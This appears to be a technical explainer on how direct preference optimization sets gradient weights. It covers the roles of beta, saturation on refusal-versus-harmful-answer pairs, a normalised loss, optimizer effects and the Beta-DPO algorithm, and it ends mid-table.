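# Adaptive beta and target margins in direct preference optimization

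## How DPO sets the size of the update for each preference pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred (or chosen) and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The update from a pair shrinks as the model separates the two responses, and a coefficient, β, controls how soon this happens. Several later methods change how the update shrinks. β-DPO adjusts β for each batch, SimPO drops the comparison with a reference model and adds a fixed margin, and others set a target or a weight for each pair.

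How the update size changes during training matters for safety because preference pairs are one way to teach a model to refuse. In a safety-relevant pair, the preferred response is safe and the other is harmful, such as a refusal and step-by-step compliance with a dangerous request. If the updates from such a pair become small while the model can still easily write the harmful answer, training on that pair has effectively stopped too early, and the model may remain unsafe. Whether an adaptive β or a target margin can prevent this depends on how the standard loss sets the size of its updates.

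### From comparisons to a loss

Developers usually pretrain a chat model on a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning on example answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) notes that fine-tuned models can still produce unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe text. The classic response is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns from those comparisons to score responses. The language model then trains to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point. The usual implementation keeps four models in memory and samples new text at every step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do without both the separate reward model and the sampling.

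Their derivation begins with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one. The probability is 0.5 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.88 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 0.993 when it scores 5 higher.

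RLHF looks for the policy π (the model in training) that maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But one can take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is the log-ratio gap:

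Δ = [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

In words, Δ is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The probability of the observed label becomes σ(βΔ), and the DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ(βΔ)

The product βΔ is the implicit reward margin. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a small change per token in a long response produces a large change in Δ. Δ also measures movement relative to the reference model, so a policy can have a positive Δ on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines "reward accuracy" as the share of pairs with a positive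 Δ and "ranking accuracy" as the share where the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

### Weight and direction

The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). Setting z = βΔ, the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is therefore −βσ(−βΔ). The reference model is frozen, so its two terms in Δ contribute nothing when one differentiates with respect to the parameters of the policy. The chain rule then gives:

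∇L = −βσ(−βΔ) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

(Readers who check this against the paper should use the main text. The appendix derivation by Rafailov and colleagues ends with the sign inside the sigmoid reversed.)

The bracketed vector, the gradient of the chosen log-probability minus that of the rejected one, gives the direction of the update. The scalar βσ(−βΔ) is the gradient weight, which sets how strongly the pair moves the parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding weight, which Wang and colleagues call the "gradient coefficient", is 1 for every token. In DPO, the factor σ(−βΔ) equals 1 − σ(βΔ), the probability that the current policy, read as a Bradley-Terry model, assigns to the opposite label, so the weight is larger for pairs where this probability is high.

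With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the numbers run as follows.

| Log-ratio gap Δ | Implicit reward margin βΔ | Factor σ(−βΔ) | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −5 | 0.993 | 0.0993 |
| −20 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.0881 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.0119 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.0047 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so Δ is zero and the weight is β/2 on every pair. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at four values of β spanning a factor of twenty, and found that the initial gradient divided by β was constant to within roughly 2%. β therefore scales the whole update, as well as setting where the weight starts to fade. On a pair that the policy pushes in the wrong direction, the weight rises towards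 a ceiling of β, only twice its starting value. On a pair that the policy separates well, the weight falls towards zero, which is called saturation, and the fall is exponential once βΔ is large.

Saturation helps protect the model from damage during training. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weighting, which simply maximises the log-probability of chosen responses and minimises that of rejected ones. On a summarisation task, it produced text that degenerated into the word "when" repeated for line after line. They attributed this to the unconstrained minimisation. A log-probability has no lower bound, so a loss that keeps lowering it for rejected responses can damage the model as a whole. Any method that delays saturation gives up some of this protection, even if a paper presents the fading as a plain defect.

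The table also shows that the logistic loss gives the largest weights to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly relative to the reference model. This rules out the common diagnosis that a pair gets too small an update merely because it is ranked wrongly in this sense. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the gradient is small whenever the reference model leans far enough towards the rejected response. This is wrong at the first step, where the reference model's leaning cancels out of Δ and the pair gets β/2 like any other. Their argument does hold later in training, when the policy has moved part of the way towards the correct order.

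### Three kinds of hard pair

Papers on preference training use "hard" for at least three different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful in another.

When the policy ranks a pair wrongly in the sense just described, Δ is below zero and the weight lies between β/2 and β, so the update is strong even if the label is wrong. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes DPO prone to overfitting mislabelled pairs. If an annotator picked the worse response, a sensible policy will appear to misrank the pair, and the loss will push it strongly towards the annotator's choice. In safety data, that choice may be a harmful answer. A method that raises the weight on misranked pairs also raises it on these mislabelled ones.

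When the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one, the policy starts with the same ranking. As training corrects this, Δ grows and the weight shrinks, possibly long before the policy ranks the pair correctly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premature satisfaction" and gives an example in which the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response is 3 below that for the rejected one, and training has narrowed the deficit to 1. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, yet Δ = 2, and with β = 1 the factor σ(−βΔ) has already dropped to 0.119. This result depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the same pair would keep a factor of 0.45, and the factor would fall to 0.119 only if the deficit had started at 30 and narrowed to 10. A reference model that favors the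 rejected response is therefore a problem when the deficit is large compared with 1/β.

Chen and colleagues state the same relation as a theorem. Let c be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if its loss on the pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.47 for c = 5, 0.049 for c = 30 and about 0.00005 for c = 100, compared with a starting loss of 0.69. Δ equals c when the ranking flips, so the gradient weight at that point is βσ(−βc). For c = 30 and the same β, this is less than a tenth of the starting weight.

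In their main run, Chen and colleagues followed 1,000 training pairs while a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. By the point of lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. The loss still fell steadily, mostly because the model widened the gap between responses in pairs it already ranked correctly. Yuan and colleagues counted wrongly ranked pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 61,000 training pairs. Even a reference model already trained with SimPO ranked the rejected response higher in about 45% of the pairs.

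Neither figure isolates the effect of saturation. In the Pythia run, many more pairs flipped when training continued far past the best validation loss, so the gradient had weakened but not vanished, and the 10% result depends partly on when training stops. The 45% figure uses summed log-probabilities, which tend to be lower for longer responses. Chosen responses tend to be longer, so some of the "opposed" pairs probably reflect only a difference in length.

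Researchers also disagree about whether failing to flip a pair's ranking is a flaw. Under RLHF, the optimal gap Δ for a pair is the true difference in score divided by β. Chen and colleagues express this in terms of the proportion of people who prefer the chosen response. If 90% do and β = 0.1, the optimal Δ is log(9)/0.1, or about 22. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 22, the optimal policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Yang and colleagues accept that this trade-off is correct under the RLHF objective, but argue that it is not what people who use preference data want. Their objection seems strongest for safety-relevant pairs, where few developers would let a harmful answer win because the starting model favoured it, and is weaker for matters of taste. Yuan and colleagues concede that the reference model may disagree with a label because the label is wrong,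 in which case a stronger push amplifies the noise. Better ranking also does not guarantee a better model. In the Pythia experiments, the share of correctly ranked pairs and the quality of the generated text rose together early on, then moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference model.

A pair can also be "hard" because its two responses barely differ. The update can then be tiny even when the weight is not small, because the two gradients in the bracket nearly cancel. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case in a simplified version of DPO in which each response has a fixed feature vector. Each pair pushes the model along the difference between its two vectors, with a weight that starts at β/2 and decays as the margin grows. The paper's example is a programming task whose answer is the maximum of a list. A rejected answer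 that returns the minimum differs from the correct one in exactly the skill being taught. One that returns the larger of zero and the maximum shares that skill and differs only in an unneeded lower bound, so the difference vector contains little that teaches the task.

An indirect test of this idea varied which model wrote the rejected answers. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 59.7% of held-out coding problems when the rejected answers came from a model of its own size, and 63.3% when they came from a 1-billion-parameter model. This fits the account of near misses, but the test did not measure the length of the difference vector, and coding errors may be a poor guide to refusals. Near-identical responses are also easier to mislabel because annotators have little to distinguish them. β and target margins change only the weight on each pair, so increasing the weight on near-identical responses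 multiplies a vector that is short or points in a nearly random direction.

Direction can fail in another way, too: a strong update can widen the gap while the chosen response itself becomes less probable (likelihood displacement).

### A refusal against a harmful answer

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A prompt asks for something dangerous. The chosen response is a 20-token refusal with an average log-probability of −3.0 per token under the reference model. The rejected response is a 300-token harmful answer with an average of −1.0. The reference model therefore gives a typical token of the refusal a probability of about 5%, and a typical token of the harmful answer about 37%.

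Suppose that training lowers the harmful answer by 0.1 per token, to −1.1, and leaves the refusal where it was. The total for the harmful answer goes from −300 to −330, and the total for the refusal stays at −60. So:

Δ = [−60 − (−60)] − [−330 − (−300)] = 0 + 30 = 30

With β = 0.1, the implicit reward margin is 3, and the factor σ(−βΔ) falls from 0.5 to 0.047. The gradient weight, which is β times this factor, falls from 0.05 to 0.0047. This loss of gradient matters for safety because a typical token of the harmful answer still has a probability of about 33%, against 5% for a typical token of the refusal.

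It is so abrupt because the harmful answer is long. Changing the log-probability by 0.1 per token changes the total by 30 for the harmful answer but only 2 for the refusal, so DPO can reach a large Δ by slightly lowering the log-probability of each of 300 tokens. The loss would be the same for a much better outcome. If training had left the harmful answer unchanged and raised the refusal from −3.0 to −1.5 per token, Δ would again be 30 and the weight again 0.0047, but the refusal would be about ten trillion times more probable than before.

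If the policy continued in the same way, another 0.1 per token would bring Δ to 60 and the factor to 0.0025. Bringing the harmful answer down to the refusal's −3.0 per token would require a Δ of 600, where the factor is around 10^(−26), but in practice the pair would have stopped contributing long before then.

Whether the reference model ranks this pair wrongly depends on the measure. The refusal has the higher total log-probability, −60 against −300, so Chen and colleagues' main measure would count the pair as correct from the start. The harmful answer ranks higher only when log-probability is averaged per token. They report both versions and warn that the per-token one may mean little in practice, because it is unclear how to sample text from length-normalised probabilities. But the totals are hardly a better guide to whether the model will comply. Any particular 300-token text is extremely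 improbable, and the pair contains only one of a vast number of possible harmful answers. The per-token figure at least describes how readily the model continues such an answer once it has begun.

The choice of measure matters because Yuan and colleagues' remedy for premature satisfaction applies only when the reference model's total log-probability is higher for the rejected response. On this pair the total is 240 higher for the refusal, so their loss would be identical to DPO's and the weight would still fall to 0.0047.

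## What changing beta does to the gradient

With β = 0.1, the gradient weight on the refusal pair dropped from 0.05 to 0.0047 while the model could still easily write the harmful answer. A smaller β keeps the factor σ(−βΔ) near 0.5 over a wider range of gaps. But the weight is β times that factor, so a smaller β also scales down every update from the first step. β therefore both multiplies the update and sets the gap at which the update fades. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same two effects for a SimPO-type loss.

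For the refusal pair, the two roles pull in opposite directions.

| β | Weight at Δ = 0 | Weight at Δ = 30 | Weight at Δ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0043 | 0.0035 |
| 0.04 | 0.0200 | 0.0093 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.0047 | 0.0002 |

At a gap of 30, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the weight slightly smaller. At a gap of 60, the same cut makes it about fourteen times larger. For a given gap Δ, the weight is largest when βΔ is about 1.28, so the β that maximizes it is about 0.043 for a gap of 30 and 0.021 for a gap of 60. The β that gives a pair the strongest update therefore falls as training widens the pair's gap.

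This assumes a fixed learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient at each step. A developer who cuts β tenfold can also raise the learning rate tenfold. The refusal pair's effective weight would then start at 0.05, as before, but fall to 0.043 at a gap of 30, compared with 0.0047 under the original settings.

### Two opposite readings of β

Most practical advice treats β as a penalty for moving away from the reference model, as in the RLHF objective. The optimal gap under that objective is proportional to 1/β, so a smaller β should produce a larger change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) labels 0.01 "very aggressive" and recommends 0.5 for safety fine-tuning that must not damage other capabilities. Some measurements fit this reading. *Antislop* (2025) used DPO to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases. At β = 1.0, its writing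 quality fell by less than 1%, but training suppressed only 74.7% of the list. Lower values of β reduced quality much more.

Other papers interpret β the opposite way. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure to follow the preferences. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports a result of that kind for a small add-on trained with DPO to make a model safer. The rate of toxic output stayed at about 0.24 at β = 0.1 but fell to about 0.12 at β = 0.3, with some loss of fluency. Following the usual advice to lower β for a stronger effect would have made this add-on less effective.

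### Where training stops

Kruzhilov shows how both readings can be right at different values of β. His model assumes that updates on a pair no longer matter once its gradient weight falls below a tolerance τ. Noise between batches, a learning rate that decays over the run and a limited number of steps all contribute to τ. The gap at which training stops, Δ*, follows from setting the weight equal to the tolerance:

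βσ(−βΔ*) = τ

1 + e^(βΔ*) = β/τ

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The formula gives a positive gap only if β is greater than 2τ. Every pair starts with a weight of β/2, so for β ≤ 2τ the weight is at or below the tolerance before training begins, and the model predicts no movement. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone.

Above the dead zone, a larger β raises the logarithm and lowers the 1/β in front of it. The logarithm has the larger effect at first, so the stopping gap Δ* grows with β. Setting the derivative of Δ* to zero and writing v for β/τ − 1 gives log v = 1 + 1/v. The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the stopping gap peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ, where it equals about 0.278/τ. Beyond the peak, a larger β means an earlier stop, which matches the usual reading.

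With τ = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012. A run at β = 0.001 starts with a weight of 0.0005, which is below τ, so training should not change the model. The stopping gap is about 424 at β = 0.002, peaks at about 464 near β = 0.00275, and then falls to about 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1.

These numbers are discouraging for the refusal pair. If all the movement comes from the 300-token harmful answer, a gap of 51 lowers its log-probability by 0.17 per token, and the probability of a typical token falls only from 37% to 31%. At the peak it falls to about 8%. Lowering the harmful answer to the refusal's per-token level would take a gap of 600, which no value of β reaches at this tolerance.

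The tolerance τ depends on the learning rate. In the model, each step changes the gap by the learning rate times the gradient weight times g², where g measures how sensitive the gap is to the parameters. Doubling the learning rate doubles how far a given weight moves the gap, which halves τ. This doubles the largest gap any β can reach and halves the β that reaches it. A peak near 0.00275 is therefore specific to one training setup, and it would be a mistake to copy it as a recommended value.

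### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov tested the prediction on HelpSteer3, a public dataset with about 36,000 training pairs after he removed ties. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, and used the same learning rate for every value of β. He used five random seeds for values of β near the peak, decreasing to one for the largest values. The predicted gaps below use τ = 0.0006, and the measured columns are averages over validation data.

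| β | Predicted stopping gap | Mean measured gap | KL from the reference model, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | no movement | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | no movement | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

Because the gradient at the first step is proportional to β, the run at β = 0.01 began with about five times the gradient of the run at 0.002. It still ended closer to the reference model, with a KL of 0.54 per token compared with 0.83 for the run at 0.002. The runs at 0.0005 and 0.001 also drifted less than the run at 0.002, which contradicts the rule that a smaller β permits more drift.

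Kruzhilov chose τ to make the predicted peak fall where the measured one did, so the peak's location does not test the prediction. The shape of the curve is a better test. Fitting τ separately to the shape gave 0.00064, within 6% of the first estimate, though he notes that both estimates come from the same runs. Over most of the range, the measured gaps are only about a third of the predicted ones. He attributes this to the prediction being a ceiling for one idealised pair, while the measurement is an average over many different pairs.

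In the dead zone, at β = 0.001, the mean gap still reached 28, about the same as at β = 0.04. Kruzhilov suggests that random variation between batches can move the policy even there, but his own figures fit slow, steady learning better. The learning rates over the whole run add up to about 0.91, and g was about 250 at the start. At β = 0.001 the weight is 0.0005, so the expected gap is 0.91 × 250² × 0.0005, or about 28. The same calculation for β = 0.0005 gives 14, against a measured 16. This estimate should hold only while the policy has barely moved, because g rises later in training. But it suggests that the runs in the dead zone were still learning when they ended, and that longer training would have widened the gap.

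The evidence is also narrow. The paper is a single-author preprint. All its experiments use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, and the largest model has 4 billion parameters. One of the three training datasets contains harmlessness comparisons, but Kruzhilov ran no safety evaluations, so the sweep measures how far a policy moved, not whether it became safer.

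### Equal losses, different policies

The two roles of β also make the training loss a poor guide to how much a model has changed. The DPO loss depends only on the product βΔ. A gap Δ of 100 at β = 0.01 and a gap of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has separated the two responses twice as far.

Kruzhilov produced this situation on UltraFeedback with two SGD runs of the same Qwen3 model. One used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used β = 0.02 with half that learning rate, which kept the product of the two the same. From the end of the first epoch (one pass through the data), the validation losses of the two runs differed by at most about 0.005. But the run with the smaller β was roughly three times as far from the reference model in KL throughout, and finished at 0.81 per token, compared with 0.28 for the other run. In a similar comparison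 on HelpSteer3, the KL ratio was about ten. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the losses matched less closely, but the KL still differed by a factor of two to three.

The run that moved further did worse on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate, corrected for answer length, was 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the run that stayed closer.

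An earlier and larger set of experiments supports the warning about loss values. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on a summarisation task with seven values of β. They found little or no relationship between a model's DPO loss and how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its summaries. As KL from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. In the runs with the loosest limits on KL, the win rate peaked after a quarter of the data, then declined.

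Methods that try to keep gradients from vanishing on hard pairs can make the model worse at the general task, because a stronger or longer-lasting gradient moves the policy further, and performance declines beyond some distance. Both studies measured the quality of ordinary answers, so it is unknown whether refusals would follow the same curve.

### Removing the multiplier

Kruzhilov's proposed fix is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

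L_norm = (1/β) · log[(1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2] = (L − log 2) / β

He calls this the normalised centred-softplus loss. Dividing by a positive number and subtracting a constant cannot move the minimum, so the optimal policy for a given β is the same as under DPO. The gradient weight becomes σ(−βΔ), without the β in front. Every run now starts with a weight of 0.5, and the stopping gap becomes

Δ* = (1/β) · log[(1 − τ)/τ]

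where τ is now a tolerance on σ(−βΔ) alone. With the tolerance fixed, this formula has neither a dead zone nor a peak. Halving β doubles the stopping gap, which restores the usual reading of β. The loss values also become informative: in the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses under the new formula were −17.5 and −9.0, close to the factor of two between the values of β.

Kruzhilov claims no performance gain from the normalised loss, and none should be expected. Under SGD, the normalised loss with a learning rate of 0.00001 takes the same steps as standard DPO with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. Kruzhilov compared the two losses at matched learning rates over eight seeds on HelpSteer3. The length-corrected win rates were 54.7% for standard DPO and 55.5% for the normalised version, and he found no statistically significant difference on any measure.

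At the same β, the factor σ(−βΔ) is identical in both losses, so the update on the refusal pair fades equally early. The normalised loss avoids what he calls "premature saturation" only because it makes it possible to choose a smaller β, and so delay the fade, without slowing training.

As β approaches zero, the normalised loss becomes −Δ/2, which is linear, so its gradient does not shrink as Δ grows. This loss has essentially the same form as the unweighted objective that made a summarisation model degenerate into repeating the word "when". Kruzhilov's runs at β = 0 did not collapse in that way, but they were less stable than any run with a positive β.

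### How much Adam hides

Few developers train language models with plain SGD. Most use Adam or AdamW, a variant that treats weight decay separately. These optimizers keep a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and move each parameter by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, lists it as an advantage that rescaling the gradient leaves the size of the updates unchanged. If β multiplies every gradient, it multiplies both m and √v, and it cancels. Only ε escapes the cancellation, because after dividing through by β it becomes ε/β.

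The multiplier therefore reappears only when β is extremely small. Kruzhilov estimated that, with the default ε of 10^(−8), the first updates would shrink by half at a β of about 0.00001 for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model and less than a tenth of that for the Qwen3 model. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.2, which is roughly 900 to 300,000 times higher, depending on the model and the value chosen. In his AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, the policy hardly left the reference model at β = 0.000001 and below but learned clearly at β = 0.001, which agrees with the estimate.

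So the peak in the HelpSteer3 sweep comes mostly from using SGD at a fixed learning rate. In an ordinary AdamW run, a smaller β should let the policy move further, as the usual advice assumes. This makes the toxicity result from *Patching LLM Like Software* hard to explain, since its β values ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A second loss term might explain it. Adam cancels a factor that multiplies the whole gradient, but if β scales only one of two loss terms, it still changes the balance between them.

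Adam also leaves the balance between pairs in a batch unchanged, and β matters most for the refusal pair through its effect on that balance. At β = 0.1 and a gap of 30, the pair's factor is 9% of the factor for a pair that has not moved yet. At β = 0.01 it is 85%. Lowering β under AdamW therefore gives the refusal pair a larger share of each update, but it does the same for every other pair with a large gap, including those the model has already learned well. It also weakens the priority that DPO gives to misranked pairs. At β = 0.1, a pair with a gap of −20 gets more than seven times the weight of a pair with a gap of +20, but at β = 0.01 it gets only 1.2 times as much.

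The cancellation also requires β to stay the same throughout training. *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on training with low-precision numbers, states that a scaling factor has no effect under Adam if it is constant over all timesteps. With the usual settings, v averages over roughly the last thousand steps. If β doubles for a single batch, that batch's gradient roughly doubles while v hardly changes, so the batch has about twice its normal influence on the model. A method such as β-DPO, which sets a new β for each batch, therefore changes the size of the updates as well as the point where they fade, even under Adam.

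## Beta-DPO: adjusting beta batch by batch

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) set a new β for each batch. They raise β when the policy already separates the preferred and rejected responses well and lower it when the policy separates them poorly, because they expect a lower β to give "assertive updates". They also drop a fifth of the pairs in each batch, mostly those with unusual margins.

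### The experiment behind the rule

Wu and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH), which contains about 170,000 dialogues. They called the original pairs "low gap" because the two responses in a pair tend to be similar in quality. For a "high gap" version, they kept every chosen response and replaced the rejected one with text from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. For a third dataset, they mixed the two in equal parts. They trained Pythia models of three sizes for one epoch at several fixed values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen responses in the test data.

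On low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from about 42% to 33%. On high-gap data, a larger β raised the win rate. Wu and colleagues concluded that closely matched pairs are informative and should have a low β, while easy, high-gap pairs need a high β to prevent overfitting. *ξ-DPO* attributes the same finding to the two effects of β on the gradient. If high-gap pairs separate quickly, a larger β stops the model from training on them for too long.

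However, the two datasets differ in more than the quality gap. The rejected text in the high-gap data comes from the same family of models as the policy, so the policy probably assigns it a high likelihood. Each update then makes the model's own typical output less likely, and a low β lets this continue for longer. That could damage the model even if the difference in quality had no effect. The high-gap labels are also assumed, since no annotator compared the new pairs.

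A pair made up of a refusal and a harmful answer would count as "high gap" because any reader can tell the two apart. Wu and colleagues consider such pairs less informative and recommend updating on them cautiously. But the model may still easily write the harmful answer.

### The algorithm

The algorithm does not look at where a pair came from. It measures the gap with the policy's own probabilities, through a quantity that Wu and colleagues call the individual reward discrepancy:

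M_i = β0 · Δ_i

Here β0 is the base value of β, usually 0.1, and Δ_i is the log-ratio gap of pair i, so M_i is the ordinary implicit reward margin at β = β0. The symbol s denotes the spread of M, since σ denotes the logistic function. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch, by default of 64 pairs, and compute M_i for each pair.
2. Update two moving averages: M0 ← 0.9 · M0 + 0.1 · (batch mean of M), and s ← 0.9 · s + 0.1 · (batch standard deviation of M).
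3. Sample 80% of the batch without replacement, giving each pair a sampling weight proportional to exp(−(M_i − M0)² / (2s²)).
4. Set β for the batch: β_batch = [1 + α(mean M − M0)] · β0.
5. Compute the DPO loss on the sampled pairs with β_batch, and update the model.

The pseudocode filters the pairs before calculating β, so the mean in step 4 presumably covers only the pairs that remain. The coefficient α sets how strongly β responds, and α = 0 gives a fixed β. Wu and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 2.0 and usually found the best results between 0.6 and 1.0. The example run in the instructions for their reference code uses 0.6, according to Ecosyste.ms' *A Novel Alignment Approach based on Information Fusion View*, a catalogue entry for a third party's copy of the code.

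M_i depends on the policy, so β_batch does too. An implementation can treat β_batch as a constant when it differentiates the loss, or let gradients flow through it. The equations and pseudocode in *β-DPO* don't specify which. Kruzhilov lists the method's gradient weight as β_batch · σ(−β_batch · Δ), which is correct only if β_batch is treated as a constant.

The choice can make a large difference. In a batch of identical pairs, differentiating through β adds roughly αβ0²Δ to the multiplier in front of σ. With α = 0.5, β0 = 0.1 and a gap Δ of 30, that adds 0.15 to a β_batch of 0.2. On misranked pairs Δ is negative, so the extra term works against the label. Lowering Δ lowers β, which can reduce the loss on such a batch. The calculations below treat β_batch as a constant.

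### How far β moves

M0 follows the batch means closely, which limits how much the rule can reduce saturation. With 170,000 pairs and batches of 64, one epoch takes about 2,650 steps. Suppose the average M rises steadily from 0 to 2 over that epoch. M0 then lags the batch mean by about 0.007, which raises β by about a third of one percent when α = 0.5. The average β therefore stays near 0.1 throughout, and the gradient on well-separated pairs shrinks as it does under DPO.

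The remaining adjustment responds to differences between batches, which are small in shuffled data. If M has a standard deviation of 2 across pairs, the mean of 64 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.25. With α = 0.5, β then typically moves by about 12% in either direction, between roughly 0.088 and 0.112. A wider spread of M, a larger α, or batches that group similar prompts together would produce larger swings.

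### Does a lower β give a stronger update?

Wu and colleagues trained with Adam, which largely cancels β's effect as a multiplier on the gradient when β is fixed. In their first experiment, a low β therefore mainly delayed saturation and let the policy move further, so "assertive" describes those runs fairly. In Beta-DPO itself, β changes from batch to batch, so the multiplier matters again.

This example uses larger changes in the batch mean than shuffled data would normally produce, so that both effects are easy to see. With α = 0.5, a batch mean 1 below M0 gives β = 0.05, and a batch mean 1 above M0 gives β = 0.15. The table shows the gradient weight for each.

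| Log-ratio gap Δ | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 | β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.037 | 0.088 | 0.143 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 0.0134 | 0.0119 | 0.0071 |
| 30 | 0.0091 | 0.0047 | 0.0016 |

The lower β delays saturation. The factor σ(−βΔ) falls to 0.05 at a gap of about 59 when β is 0.05, and at a gap of about 20 when β is 0.15. But at a gap of zero, a pair has only a third as much weight with the lower β. Cutting β from 0.10 to 0.05 strengthens the update only on pairs with a gap above about 17.6, and weakens it on all pairs below that, including the misranked ones. A batch with a low mean gap usually contains more of these weakened pairs, so the rule tends to weaken the updates that Wu and colleagues wanted to strengthen.

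Batches with a high mean can lose influence too. If M0 is 1 and every pair in a batch has a gap of 20, then M is 2, β rises to 0.15, and the weight falls from DPO's 0.0119 to 0.0071. If every pair has a gap of 0, β falls to 0.05 and the weight halves from 0.05 to 0.025. In this example, the rule reduces the influence of unusual batches on both sides of the average, and the poorly separated batch loses more in absolute terms.

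If a whole batch consists of pairs like the refusal example, with a gap of 30 and M = 3, while M0 is still 1, β doubles to 0.2 and the weight on each pair drops from about 0.0047 to 0.0005. The policy has only slightly lowered the probability of the harmful answers, but the rule cuts the remaining gradient to about a tenth because the gap is large. A developer who runs safety data as a separate stage might see this in the first few batches. M0 would then catch up within a few dozen steps and β would return to 0.1, which would only bring the weight back to DPO's 0.0047.

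In shuffled data, a single refusal pair hardly affects the mean, so the other 63 pairs almost entirely determine its β, however difficult the pair itself is. If they are poorly separated and β falls to 0.088, the refusal pair's weight rises to about 0.0059. If they are well separated and β rises to 0.112, the weight falls to about 0.0038. Rho (2025) similarly objects in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that a batch mixing easy and hard pairs gets one compromise value of β.

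### What the filter removes

Wu and colleagues added the filter because HH contains pairs with extreme values of M. They regard a very high M as a sign that the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a very low M as a sign that the pair may be mislabelled. The filter treats both extremes alike. In conference slides from October 2024, they say the filter helps stability and do not claim it as a new filtering method.

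DPO weights pairs above and below M0 differently, so the filter affects the two sides unequally. The next table assumes M0 = 1, s = 2, β = 0.1 and normally distributed values of M. The last column multiplies the DPO weight by the chance that the pair stays in the batch.

| M | Gap Δ | DPO weight | Chance of staying | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.0007 | 31% | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.0047 | 81% | 0.0038 |
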